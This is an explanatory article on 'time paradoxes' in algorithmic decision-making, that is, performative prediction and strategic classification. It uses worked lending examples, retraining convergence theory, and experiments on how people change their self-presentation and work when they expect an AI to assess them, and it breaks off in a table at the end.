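# Time paradoxes in algorithmic decision-making: when deploying an algorithm changes the behaviour it was trained on

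## What is a time paradox in algorithmic decision-making?

Banks, courts, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to make or guide decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, release a defendant before trial, or call a patient back after discharge. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions where risk assessment tools inform judges' pretrial decisions. Developers usually build such a model from records of past cases in which a person made the decision, and they test it on more records of the same kind. This works as long as people keep behaving as they did in the records. But a decision subject, such as a borrower or a defendant, can find out or guess that an algorithm has taken over, and may then behave differently.

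A time paradox occurs when deploying an algorithm changes people's behaviour in a way that makes a previously correct decision wrong. The development world consists of the conditions under which the training data arose, usually with humans making the decisions. The deployment world consists of the conditions once the algorithm makes or shapes those decisions. "Time" refers to the order of the two worlds. The phrase has no settled use in research. Most of the relevant work is called either performative prediction, the mathematical study of models whose deployment changes the data they are applied to, or strategic classification, the study of how people adapt to a rule they know or guess.

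### A lender and its borrowers

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Each borrower receives 100 from a lender and owes 125. Borrowers either repay in full or pay nothing. If a fraction *p* of them repays, the expected profit on a loan is 125*p* − 100, so the lender breaks even when 80% repay. One group of borrowers has the same income, job and credit history on file. They repay 90% of the time when a loan officer decides, and 70% of the time when they know that an algorithm decides.

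| Who decides | Repayment | Expected profit on a loan | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | 90% | 12.5 | Lend |
| Algorithm, known to borrowers | 70% | −12.5 | Refuse |

All the training data come from the officers' files, so the algorithm learns to lend to this profile. Once it is deployed, each of those loans loses 12.5 on average. The lender retrains on the new repayments, and the new model refuses the same borrowers. If the officers take these borrowers back, repayment returns to 90%, and a model trained on the newest files recommends lending again. A lender that always relies on its latest data can repeat this cycle indefinitely. If nobody takes the borrowers back, the cycle stops, but only because refused applicants generate no repayment records, which leaves the lender with no new evidence for or against the refusal.

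The same borrowers can be good risks under one condition and bad risks under another. Borrowers with this profile repay with probability 0.9 when an officer decides and 0.7 when a known algorithm decides. The profile has no single repayment rate that holds regardless of who decides, and the apparent paradox comes from assuming that it does. More data from the officers' files would not have helped, because officers made every decision in them. A million more loans would have made the 90% estimate more precise, and a test on loans held back from training would have confirmed it.

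If an algorithm decides, refusing loans, as the retrained model recommends, is the right decision, but it earns the lender nothing. The loan officers earned 12.5 a loan, before their wages. The lender may therefore have an accurate model, a correct decision for the deployment world, and a worse business than before. For this reason, Liu and colleagues argue that putting a decision system into use is a change of policy, which an organisation must compare with what it would otherwise do. They borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for that alternative, which in this example is the loan officer.

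Repayment in the example depends on who borrowers believe is making the decision, so hiding the algorithm seems to remove the difficulty. Suppose that a fraction *q* of borrowers believe an algorithm decides. Repayment is then 0.9 − 0.2*q* and profit is 12.5 − 25*q*. If no one suspects an algorithm, it earns the full 12.5 and the training data predict repayment correctly. The lender loses money once more than half of the borrowers believe an algorithm decides. The formula also implies that borrowers who wrongly suspect an officer of relying on an algorithm would repay less, so behaviour would shift even though the lender had deployed nothing. The example does not address whether an institution could or should keep its algorithm secret.

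### Three routes to the shift

The example leaves open why repayment falls. There are at least three ways it could, and they respond to different remedies.

One is a trust-based response, a change in behaviour caused by the belief that a machine, not a person, makes the decision. The borrower need not know how the algorithm works. Perhaps she felt some obligation to the loan officer who met her and took a chance on her, but feels none towards a scoring system. This response can occur even if the loan, the terms and the rule are unchanged.

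A strategic response depends on the rule, because people change their behaviour to get a better decision from criteria that they know or guess. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, describe the usual assumption in the literature on gaming that once a model becomes public, interested parties find the proxies it relies on and alter them, which makes the model much less valuable. Strictly, gaming changes the measured feature without changing the quality behind it, whereas improvement changes the quality itself. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model of student success counts the books in a household. This is gaming if nobody reads the books, but may be improvement if somebody does.

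Gaming can lower the lender's repayment rate from 90% to 70% without any borrower becoming less reliable. Suppose that people who would repay only half the time learn which profile the algorithm favours and arrange their finances to match it, until they make up half of all applicants with that profile. The original borrowers still repay 90% of the time and the newcomers 50%, so the average is 70%. An analyst looking only at the repayment rate could not tell this from a loss of trust. The difference matters because presenting the algorithm in a friendlier way might persuade borrowers who had felt no obligation to a machine to repay, but it would do nothing about the newcomers.

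The decision can also change the outcome that the model predicts. A bank charges an applicant it rates as risky a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, and the applicant defaults. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) adds two medical examples. In the first, a hospital uses a model to find patients likely to be readmitted and gives them extra follow-up care. If the care works, they stay well and the prediction turns out to be wrong. In the second, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment because a model forecasts death, and the patient then dies as predicted.

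In these cases, an algorithm can change behaviour even if nobody knows it exists. Keeping it secret therefore doesn't help a borrower struggling with a higher interest rate, though secrecy seemed to solve the problem completely when the change came only from people's beliefs about the algorithm. An algorithm can have this effect only if its decisions differ from those of the people it replaces. If it charged every borrower exactly what the officers would have charged, it could still provoke distrust, but its rates could not cause extra defaults. Kehrenberg and colleagues think the interest-rate problem might be solved by predicting default separately for each rate, and they consider customers who strategically change their financial features the harder case.

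A deployed algorithm can change the behaviour it was trained on in more than one way at once. The readmission model in Fybish and Susnjak's account changes outcomes through the care it triggers, and it also gives patients who want that care a reason to exaggerate their symptoms at the discharge interview.

### How it differs from ordinary drift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Most shifts have causes unrelated to how people react to a model, such as ageing populations, rising prices or factory closures. Fybish and Susnjak call these shifts exogenous, and call shifts caused by the model's own deployment endogenous. For example, a fall in loan repayment after a model replaces loan officers is endogenous if repayment would not have fallen had the officers stayed.

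If a recession rather than an algorithm had lowered the repayment rate of the lender's borrowers from 90% to 70%, the records would show the same drop, but retraining would work. The new model would refuse these borrowers, and returning them to the officers would not restore the old rate, because the recession would affect the officers' borrowers too. The new model's predictions would stay accurate until the economy changed again, whereas in a time paradox they stay accurate only as long as the lender keeps the arrangement that caused the drop.

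Comparing repayment before and after deployment therefore cannot show whether changing conditions or the algorithm caused the fall, and both may have contributed. If officers had continued to handle some borrowers of the same profile, and those borrowers now repaid 85% of the time against 70% under the algorithm, one could attribute 5 points of the fall to changing conditions and 15 to the algorithm, provided the two groups were otherwise alike. Real institutions seldom have such a comparison. New Jersey introduced algorithmic risk assessment for pretrial decisions in 2017. Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention since then, but warn that such success stories are difficult to separate from the wider movement for prosecutorial reform.

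Poor performance in a new setting is even weaker evidence of a time paradox. Liu and colleagues describe an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed hospital warning system, in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. This doesn't establish a time paradox, because a model can fail at a second hospital when the patients or records are different there, even if nobody has changed their behaviour in response to it.

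### Merton, Goodhart and Lucas

Social scientists wrote about predictions that change their own subject matter long before the first trained credit models. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a fictitious bank in 1932, solvent and well run, whose depositors hear a rumour that it is failing. They queue to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. Merton, a sociologist, defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which then makes the false definition come true. He thought this was peculiar to human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. He also noted that the error is hard to dislodge because the prophet can cite what happened as proof of having been right from the start.

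The lender's first model is closer to what Merton, in a footnote, called a "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. Later writers usually call this a self-defeating prophecy. The lender's forecast of 90% repayment was correct under the conditions it was based on, but stopped being correct when the lender used a machine to act on it.

Merton's main application contains the same loop. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that Black workers were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many other jobs, these workers had little except the jobs that strikes opened up, and taking those jobs seemed to confirm the charge. Merton thought the exclusion came first because Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from the industries whose unions had begun to admit Black workers. The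 behaviour used to justify exclusion changed once the unions changed their decision, much as the borrowers' repayment recovers when the officers take them back.

The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and "Barnesian performativity" among the names the idea has had since. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) reports an experiment in which telling people their algorithmic score moved their behaviour towards it, even when the score was fundamentally wrong.

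Economists encountered the problem in policy. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, reprinted a paper on the United Kingdom's troubled attempt to run a new system of monetary control after 1971. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that central banks in the early 1970s each targeted whichever measure of the money supply had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and inflation of the period could have explained some of that, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. This kind of comparison helps to distinguish a response to the policy from ordinary drift. His law states that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a throwaway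 line and says that it rested on limited observation. The version most people quote, that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Robert Lucas's 1976 critique supplied the deeper analysis that Goodhart disclaimed. An econometric model summarises the decisions of people who were doing the best they could under the policy then in force. When the policy changes, their best decisions change, and so do the relationships in the model. The classic case is the Phillips curve, a historical relationship between inflation and unemployment that governments mistook for a set of options they could choose from. A model could be free of estimation errors, describe the old regime perfectly and forecast well within it, and still give no guidance about the new one. The lender's 90% figure has the same limitation.

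These older ideas do not cover everything that can happen when an algorithm takes over. Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that performative prediction is more than Goodhart's law under a new name. Their counterexample is a navigation system that sends drivers down the fastest road, which then jams because they all take it, though no driver was trying to manipulate anything. The trust-based response fits the older ideas even less neatly. Merton's depositors react to what the prophecy asserts, and the people in Lucas's argument react to a change in incentives. A borrower who repays a loan officer but not a machine may have learned nothing new about her prospects and face the same terms as before. An economist could account for her behaviour by including the lender's identity in her preferences, but Lucas's critique gives no reason to expect that it belongs there.

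## How is the problem stated mathematically?

Merton and Lucas described predictions that change what they predict, but neither offered a way to work out whether a lender that keeps retraining its model will ever be able to stop. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provided one. It dropped only one assumption from the standard theory of machine learning, that the data come from the same source whichever model the developer chooses.

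### The distribution map

A model is represented by its parameters, a list of numbers written θ. In a credit score, these might be the weights on income and past defaults. Each case *z* consists of what the lender knew about a person and what that person later did. A loss function ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly model θ does on case *z*, and training means finding the θ with the lowest average loss. In the standard theory, all cases come from one distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that arises when each model is in use. If nothing reacted to the model, D(θ) would be the same for every θ.

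A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* from D(θ)

Since θ appears twice on the right-hand side, there are two ways to lower this risk. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls them learning, which means fitting the current data better, and steering, which means moving people towards behaviour on which the model has a lower loss.

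When a performatively stable model is deployed, no other model has a lower average loss on the resulting data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment would produce. A model can have either property without the other.

A lender can test whether its model is stable by retraining on its current records and checking whether it gets the same model back. It cannot test for optimality this way, because records collected under one model do not show how people would behave under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data collected under a stable model never give a reason to change it, although a better model may exist.

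Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data produced by the last:

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

Stable models are exactly those that this procedure leaves unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender decides how far to set credit limits above or below its standard limit. The numbers here are invented. The model's one parameter, θ, is positive for limits above the standard and negative for limits below it. Each extra unit of credit returns *z*, and departing from the standard in either direction costs θ²/2. The lender's gain over the standard limit is therefore θ*z* − θ²/2, and its loss is the negative, −θ*z* + θ²/2. Customers who receive more credit become slightly better customers, so the mean of *z* is 0.3 + 0.25θ.

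Before deployment, every customer has the standard limit, so θ = 0 and the mean return is 0.3. If the mean return stays at some value *m*, the best choice is θ = *m*, so the first trained model sets θ = 0.3. Deploying it raises the mean return to 0.375, and retraining then sets θ = 0.375. The next values are 0.394 and 0.398, and the sequence converges to 0.4, where the mean return is 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4 and retraining no longer changes θ.

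A lender that knew the map would instead put the formula for the mean into the loss before minimising it. Performative risk is then −0.3θ + 0.25θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.6.

| Model | θ | Mean return once deployed | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from before deployment | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.0675 |
| Stable | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Optimal | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

A lender at the stable model has no evidence that θ = 0.6 would be better. On its current records, with a mean return of 0.4, θ = 0.6 would gain 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.06, which is 0.02 less than the lender earns now. But deploying θ = 0.6 would raise the mean return to 0.45, which adds 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. This gain from steering exceeds the 0.02 lost to the poorer fit, so the lender would earn 0.01 more overall.

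The gap between the stable and optimal models depends on the loss function. The lender's loss equals (*z* − θ)²/2 − *z*²/2, which is half the squared prediction error minus a term that does not contain θ. On fixed data, that term does not affect which θ minimises the loss, so minimising squared error would also give θ = 0.3. It can affect the choice once θ influences *z*. If the lender cared only about prediction error, and limits changed the mean return but not its spread, the stable model at θ = 0.4 would also be optimal.

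Steering can even make the optimal model inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a model scores a biased coin and the score itself shifts the bias. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a quarter of the amount by which the score exceeds 50%. The stable score is 76.7%, which is the true chance of heads when the coin has that score. The score with the lowest average squared error is 90%, although the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. The higher score reduces the error because it makes the coin more predictable.

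### When retraining settles

Retraining converged in the credit-limit example because customers reacted mildly. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the distribution map is ε-sensitive, the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, and ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

Sensitivity measures how strongly people react to a change in the model. The map from a model's parameters to the distribution of cases is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that cases must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is small, similar models produce similar data, and if it is zero, the distribution is the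 same whichever model is deployed.

Smoothness limits how much a change in the data can affect training. The gradient of the loss on a case determines how strongly, and in which direction, that case changes the parameters. Under β-smoothness, changing either the case or the parameters by one unit changes the gradient by at most β.

Plotted against the parameters, a strongly convex loss is a bowl with a single lowest point and a curvature of at least γ. The more sharply the bowl curves, the less its lowest point moves when the data shift slightly.

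The proof combines these limits. If two models are a distance *d* apart, their data differ by at most ε*d*, so the average force on the parameters differs by at most βε*d*. In a bowl with curvature of at least γ, a force of that size can move the lowest point by at most βε*d*/γ. One round of retraining therefore brings any two models closer together if εβ/γ is below 1, and repeated rounds lead to the same model from any starting point. In the credit-limit example, β and γ are both 1, and ε is 0.25 if a change in limits shifts every customer's return equally. Each round then cuts the distance from the stable model by a factor of four, from 0.4 to 0.1 and then to 0.025.

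Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between stable and optimal models by 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the most that a one-unit change in a case can change the loss. For values of θ between 0 and 1, *L* is 1 in the example, so the bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.2. A stable model is close to optimal when reactions are weak, but the gap can be large even when retraining converges. If the mean return were 0.3 + 0.6θ, retraining would still converge, to 0.75. The gain would be 0.3θ + 0.1θ², which keeps rising as θ rises, so the optimum would be the highest limit the lender is allowed to set.

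Now suppose that generous limits tempt customers to borrow more than they can repay, and the mean return is 0.3 − 1.5θ. The first trained model is again 0.3. Deploying it lowers the mean return to −0.15, and the lender loses 0.09, whereas it would have lost nothing by keeping the standard limit. Retraining then sets limits below the standard, at −0.15, which improves repayment and raises the mean return to 0.525. The next models are 0.525, −0.4875, 1.031 and −1.247. A stable model exists at θ = 0.12, but each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by 1.5 and lands on the opposite side. Fybish and Susnjak call this kind of loop self-negating, while the earlier version, in which higher limits improved returns, was self-fulfilling.

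The lender could stop the swings by moving θ only halfway to the retrained value each time. θ would then go from 0 to 0.15, 0.1125 and 0.122, and settle at 0.12. The swings occur because the lender makes the full correction each time, as if the latest data were permanent.

Perdomo and colleagues show that dropping any one of their conditions can prevent convergence. Without strong convexity, even a tiny reaction to the model can do so. Suppose the loss is *y*θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome *y* equals 0.01θ. This loss is a straight line rather than a bowl, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. If θ starts at 0.5, *y* is positive and retraining sets θ to −1. That makes *y* negative, so the next retraining sets θ to 1, and θ then alternates between −1 and 1 forever.

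The threshold is also exact, since retraining can fail when εβ/γ equals 1, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. In the credit-limit example, a mean return of 0.3 − θ makes retraining alternate between 0 and 0.3 forever, even though there is a stable model at 0.15. A cleverer procedure does not always help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard once the ratio exceeds 1 by a fixed margin. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving PPAD-hard problems.

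Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on a credit-scoring dataset of real borrowers, but simulated how applicants would react to the model. Each applicant changed features such as the number of open credit lines, in proportion to each feature's weight in the model. Retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. The researchers chose ε themselves, so the test does not measure its size for real borrowers.

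### When can a published prediction come true?

Economists had already asked whether a prediction can remain correct when it affects what it predicts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes the economy it describes. Grunberg and Modigliani gave a formal reply in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), where they studied prices. Herbert Simon gave another the same year, using election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

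Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the argument, in which *x* is the published prediction and R(*x*) is the outcome that follows its publication, both between 0 and 1. The prediction comes true if R(*x*) = *x*. Since R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, R(*x*) must equal *x* at some point from 0 to 1 if R is continuous (has no jumps). When several quantities are predicted at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used.

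Continuity is sufficient for a self-consistent prediction to exist, but a yes-or-no decision can make R discontinuous. In the earlier lending example, borrowers repay 90% of the time under a loan officer and 70% under a known algorithm, and the lender breaks even at 80%. If the algorithm handles a loan whenever it predicts repayment of at least 80% and otherwise passes the borrower to an officer, any prediction of 80% or more leads to 70% repayment, and any lower prediction leads to 90%. R drops from 90% to 70% at the cutoff and never equals the prediction, so every prediction is wrong. Perdomo and colleagues use an example of the same form, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

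Strictly, an election also has jumps, because voters come in whole numbers. These jumps are too small to matter in a large electorate, but a cutoff can change the treatment of every borrower with the same profile at once.

The lender could remove the jump by phasing the algorithm in. Suppose the algorithm handles no borrowers when it predicts 75% repayment or less, all of them at 85% or more, and a proportionate share in between. If the borrowers handled by officers know that they are and repay as before, a prediction of 80% sends half the borrowers to officers and half to the algorithm, and comes true. But retraining would not find this prediction, because between 75% and 85% each extra point of predicted repayment lowers actual repayment by two points, so retraining overshoots. A lender that starts from the officers' 90% will predict 70% next, then 90% again. The 1954 argument shows that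 a self-consistent prediction exists, but not that anyone will reach it.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a general model of markets under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in otherwise well-behaved economies unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Where the assumptions fit people badly

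The convergence theorem requires people to react smoothly and weakly. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) still lists as the standard requirement that sensitivity be small relative to the curvature of the loss. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call such restrictions necessary in theory but "patently false in practice". The reaction jumps at the cutoff when doctors treat every patient above a risk threshold, or when schools give extra help to every pupil below a predicted chance of graduating.

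Farina and Perdomo address this by letting the institution choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data that the mixture produced. In their paper on online algorithms, they prove that any no-regret procedure produces such a mixture, however people react. A no-regret procedure updates the model as cases arrive and, in the long run, does no worse on average than the best fixed model chosen with hindsight. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps, is a no-regret procedure when the loss is convex. The proof is short because the definition of no regret is almost the same as the definition of a stable mixture.

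The lender with the 80% cutoff can reach this kind of stability and still predict badly and make no money. Suppose it chooses at random, with equal chances, between a model that predicts exactly 80% and one that predicts slightly less. The first sends borrowers to the algorithm, where 70% repay, and the second sends them to officers, where 90% repay. Over all the records 80% repay, so no single prediction would have fitted them noticeably better, and the mixture is stable to within a tiny error. But each of its predictions is 10 points off for the borrowers it applies to. The lender breaks even, losing 12.5 on each of the algorithm's loans and gaining 12.5 on each of the officers'.

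Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reaches a similar result for calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the people to whom it gives an 80% chance of repaying do repay. He proves that a randomised predictor can always closely approximate calibration, even without continuity, provided that predictions change outcomes but not people's recorded features. He also proves that such a predictor can have the worst possible performative risk. Suppose predictions are completely self-fulfilling, so that a group repays at whatever rate is predicted. Every prediction is then calibrated, but predicting 50% leaves each outcome as uncertain as a coin toss, while predicting 100% makes everyone repay and leaves no error.

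A separate difficulty is that the map may be unknown. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. A correct public prediction may therefore exist that the forecaster never finds. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the institution generally does not know D(θ), and retraining can proceed without it. But a lender needs some idea of ε to know whether retraining will converge, and it must know much more about the map to find the optimum. It can estimate the map and train against the estimate, though Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this adds estimation error.

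The alternative is to learn by deploying models and watching what happens, which takes time. The number of deployments that Farina and Perdomo's first method needed grows as a power of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted error. Their paper on minimal deployments reduces this to roughly *d* log(1/δ) for a convex loss and a model with *d* parameters, again with no restriction on how people react. They also prove that, for small δ, no method can do much better in the worst case. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture is a single stable model. With ten parameters and a permitted error of 0.001, the formula gives about 70 deployments, ignoring its constants and smaller factors. That would take decades for a lender that must wait a year to see who repays. Farina and Perdomo have in mind a social media platform that can deploy a few dozen models a year.

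Each deployment also yields only a finite sample of cases. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a central limit theorem for this setting, which lets an analyst put confidence intervals around the estimated parameters.

The most doubtful assumption about human behaviour may be that people have no memory. In the original framework, deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution of cases. But a borrower whom one algorithm treated badly may react differently to its successor than a new borrower would. In the lender example, repayment returned to 90% as soon as the officers came back, which assumes that borrowers held no grudge.

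Memory can also make a good model look bad in a short trial. In the credit limit example, where the mean return is 0.3 + 0.25θ, suppose customers respond to the average of their current and previous limits. A lender at the stable value of 0.4 tries the optimal 0.6. In the first period the mean return rises only to 0.425, and the lender gains 0.075, less than the 0.08 it earned at 0.4. The gain would rise to 0.09 in the second period, but the lender won't see this if it ends the trial after the first.

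Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee for mixtures to settings in which the data depend on the whole history of deployed models. Earlier work on such settings also required reactions to be smooth and weak. The extension makes stability achievable when people remember earlier models, but stability is still defined by comparing models on the data that actually arose, so it does not establish how people would have behaved after a different history.

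D(θ) describes what happens under each model, so it misses changes in behaviour that occur because borrowers trust an algorithm less than a loan officer. Suppose borrowers repay 90% of the time when an officer decides, but 70% when they know an algorithm does, whatever its parameters. The map is then constant across algorithms and ε is zero, so a single retraining on repayments under an algorithm gives a model that is both stable and optimal. Even this model earns the lender less than the officers did, but ε does not measure the fall in repayment because it only compares algorithms with each other. To include the officers, one would have to add the decision-maker's identity to θ, and repayment would then jump by 20 points when that entry changed.

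## Do people present themselves and work differently when an algorithm assesses them?

The 20-point fall in repayment in the lending example was invented. To measure real changes of this kind, researchers give people the same task and reward, but randomly assign them to expect assessment by either a person or an algorithm. If the two groups behave differently, the expectation caused the difference.

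Such a difference does not always lead a model to choose the wrong people. Suppose an employer accepts applicants who score at least 6 on a questionnaire, and that Maria scores 5.8 and Ben 6.1 when a person assesses them. If both score 0.3 higher when an algorithm assesses them, both pass, but the employer can restore its original decisions by raising the cut-off to 6.3. If Maria scores 0.5 higher and Ben's score stays the same, she overtakes him, and no cut-off will accept Ben and reject Maria, even if Ben would do the job better.

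### How applicants describe themselves

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people stress their analytical side and play down intuition and emotion when they expect an AI to assess them. In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college, where either an AI or a person would assess how they approached an unspecified task. On seven-point scales, people who expected the AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Both differences were a little over 0.4 standard deviations. Four replications found effects between 0.22 and 0.72 standard deviations, and a sample chosen to match the US population gave 0.30.

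These participants had nothing to gain from their answers, but a later experiment offered applicants a chance to join an exclusive pool of research participants. The 1,789 applicants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places, 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed, and 26 if they take the bottom four. The median was 18 among people who expected a human judge and 16 among those who expected an algorithm, a small shift equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

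The researchers also advertised an event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Those told in the advertisement that AI would assess them averaged 4.41, while those told that a human would assess them averaged 4.02. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment on the site and the difference was only just statistically significant.

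The participants knew nothing about the algorithm's criteria, so they had to guess. In the college experiment, they thought an AI would emphasize analytical traits much more than a person would (5.79 against 4.19 on a seven-point scale). In a statistical analysis, this belief accounted for 0.30 of the 0.41-point rise in analytical answers. But the researchers had only measured the belief, so something else could have influenced both it and the answers.

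Two further experiments therefore tried to change the belief. In the first, some of the people facing an algorithm had to write down why they might be wrong about its strengths. Their median rank total was 20, the same as for people facing a human, compared with 18 for people who faced the algorithm without this exercise. In the second, participants wrote down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Their median was 21, compared with 20 for people facing a human, which means they described themselves as even less analytical.

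These results are good evidence that the belief matters, but they don't establish how much. In a pretest, the second exercise lowered the belief only to the level people held about human assessors, so the belief alone does not explain why the answers went further. People may have picked up hints from the exercise about what to write. Many people also gave up when they reached the writing task. In the first of these experiments, 196 dropped out of the group that had to write, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups, so the people who remained may have been unusually patient or compliant.

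People respond strategically to what they think the algorithm rewards. They can do this even when the algorithm doesn't make the final decision. When Goergen and colleagues told applicants that an AI would assess them first and a human would make the final decision, the median was 19, compared with 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a human alone. People may also respond without being told that an algorithm is involved. In a survey of 1,421 job applicants who had played a recruitment company's assessment games, most suspected that an algorithm was involved, although the company had not told them who assessed the games. Applicants who suspected this more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

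### Who would pass the cut-off?

To see how the change might affect selection, Goergen and colleagues had people describe themselves twice, at least four days apart. Those who faced a different assessor each time averaged 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human. If a hypothetical employer hired everyone who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get the job only when assessed by an AI. The researchers chose this cut-off themselves but report similar patterns for others.

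A rough calculation suggests that people did not all shift by the same amount. The scores had a standard deviation of about 1. If they followed a bell curve and everyone had moved up by 0.48 points, about 18% would have crossed the line, rather than 27%. Some of that gap may be noise, because people answer the same questions somewhat differently on different days. But the effect was also stronger among younger people in the sample matched to the US population, and the researchers could no longer detect it above the age of about 62. Knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it made no detectable difference. The scale also adds some unevenness, since a person who already scores 7 cannot go higher.

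A model trained on human-assessed applicants would therefore accept too many people if it kept its old cut-off, and raising the cut-off would not fully restore the old ranking. It is harder to say whether the new ranking would be worse, because nobody hired the participants and observed their work. The closest available baseline is a group who described themselves without any mention of assessment, and they averaged 5.42. People assessed by a human averaged 5.60, so the model's training records would already contain some exaggeration, which it could learn to allow for. People assessed by an AI averaged 5.85, which is more than twice as much exaggeration. The model would then tend to overrate applicants for analytical jobs, and it might reject applicants for jobs that need intuition because they had hidden theirs.

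The University of St.Gallen's press statement on the research, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), warns of a loss of diversity in thinking styles. However, the experiments measured how people described themselves, and people can change how they describe themselves without changing how they think.

Exaggeration leads more directly to a wrong choice if human assessors notice it and an algorithm does not. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes video interviews in which applicants embellished their answers for an AI evaluator. The AI scored embellishers as highly as applicants who honestly described the same qualifications. Human evaluators who watched the videos generally marked the embellishers down. An employer that switched from human to AI evaluators could therefore get more embellishment and lose its means of catching it. Telling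 applicants how the AI would evaluate them reduced the exaggeration.

AI assessment does not always change how people present themselves in the same way. Suen and Hung (2024), in *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces*, studied impression management, the attempt to control how one comes across, in recorded video interviews. AI could increase or decrease both honest and deceptive impression management, depending on the interface. An employer might therefore change applicants' answers just by changing how its interview software looks.

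### How people work for an AI judge

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, studied the work people produced rather than how they described themselves. They paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 pictures of daily life. Each person knew whether ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade the captions on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its picture. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption from 0 to 9, regardless of which grader the writer had expected.

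| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average writing time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

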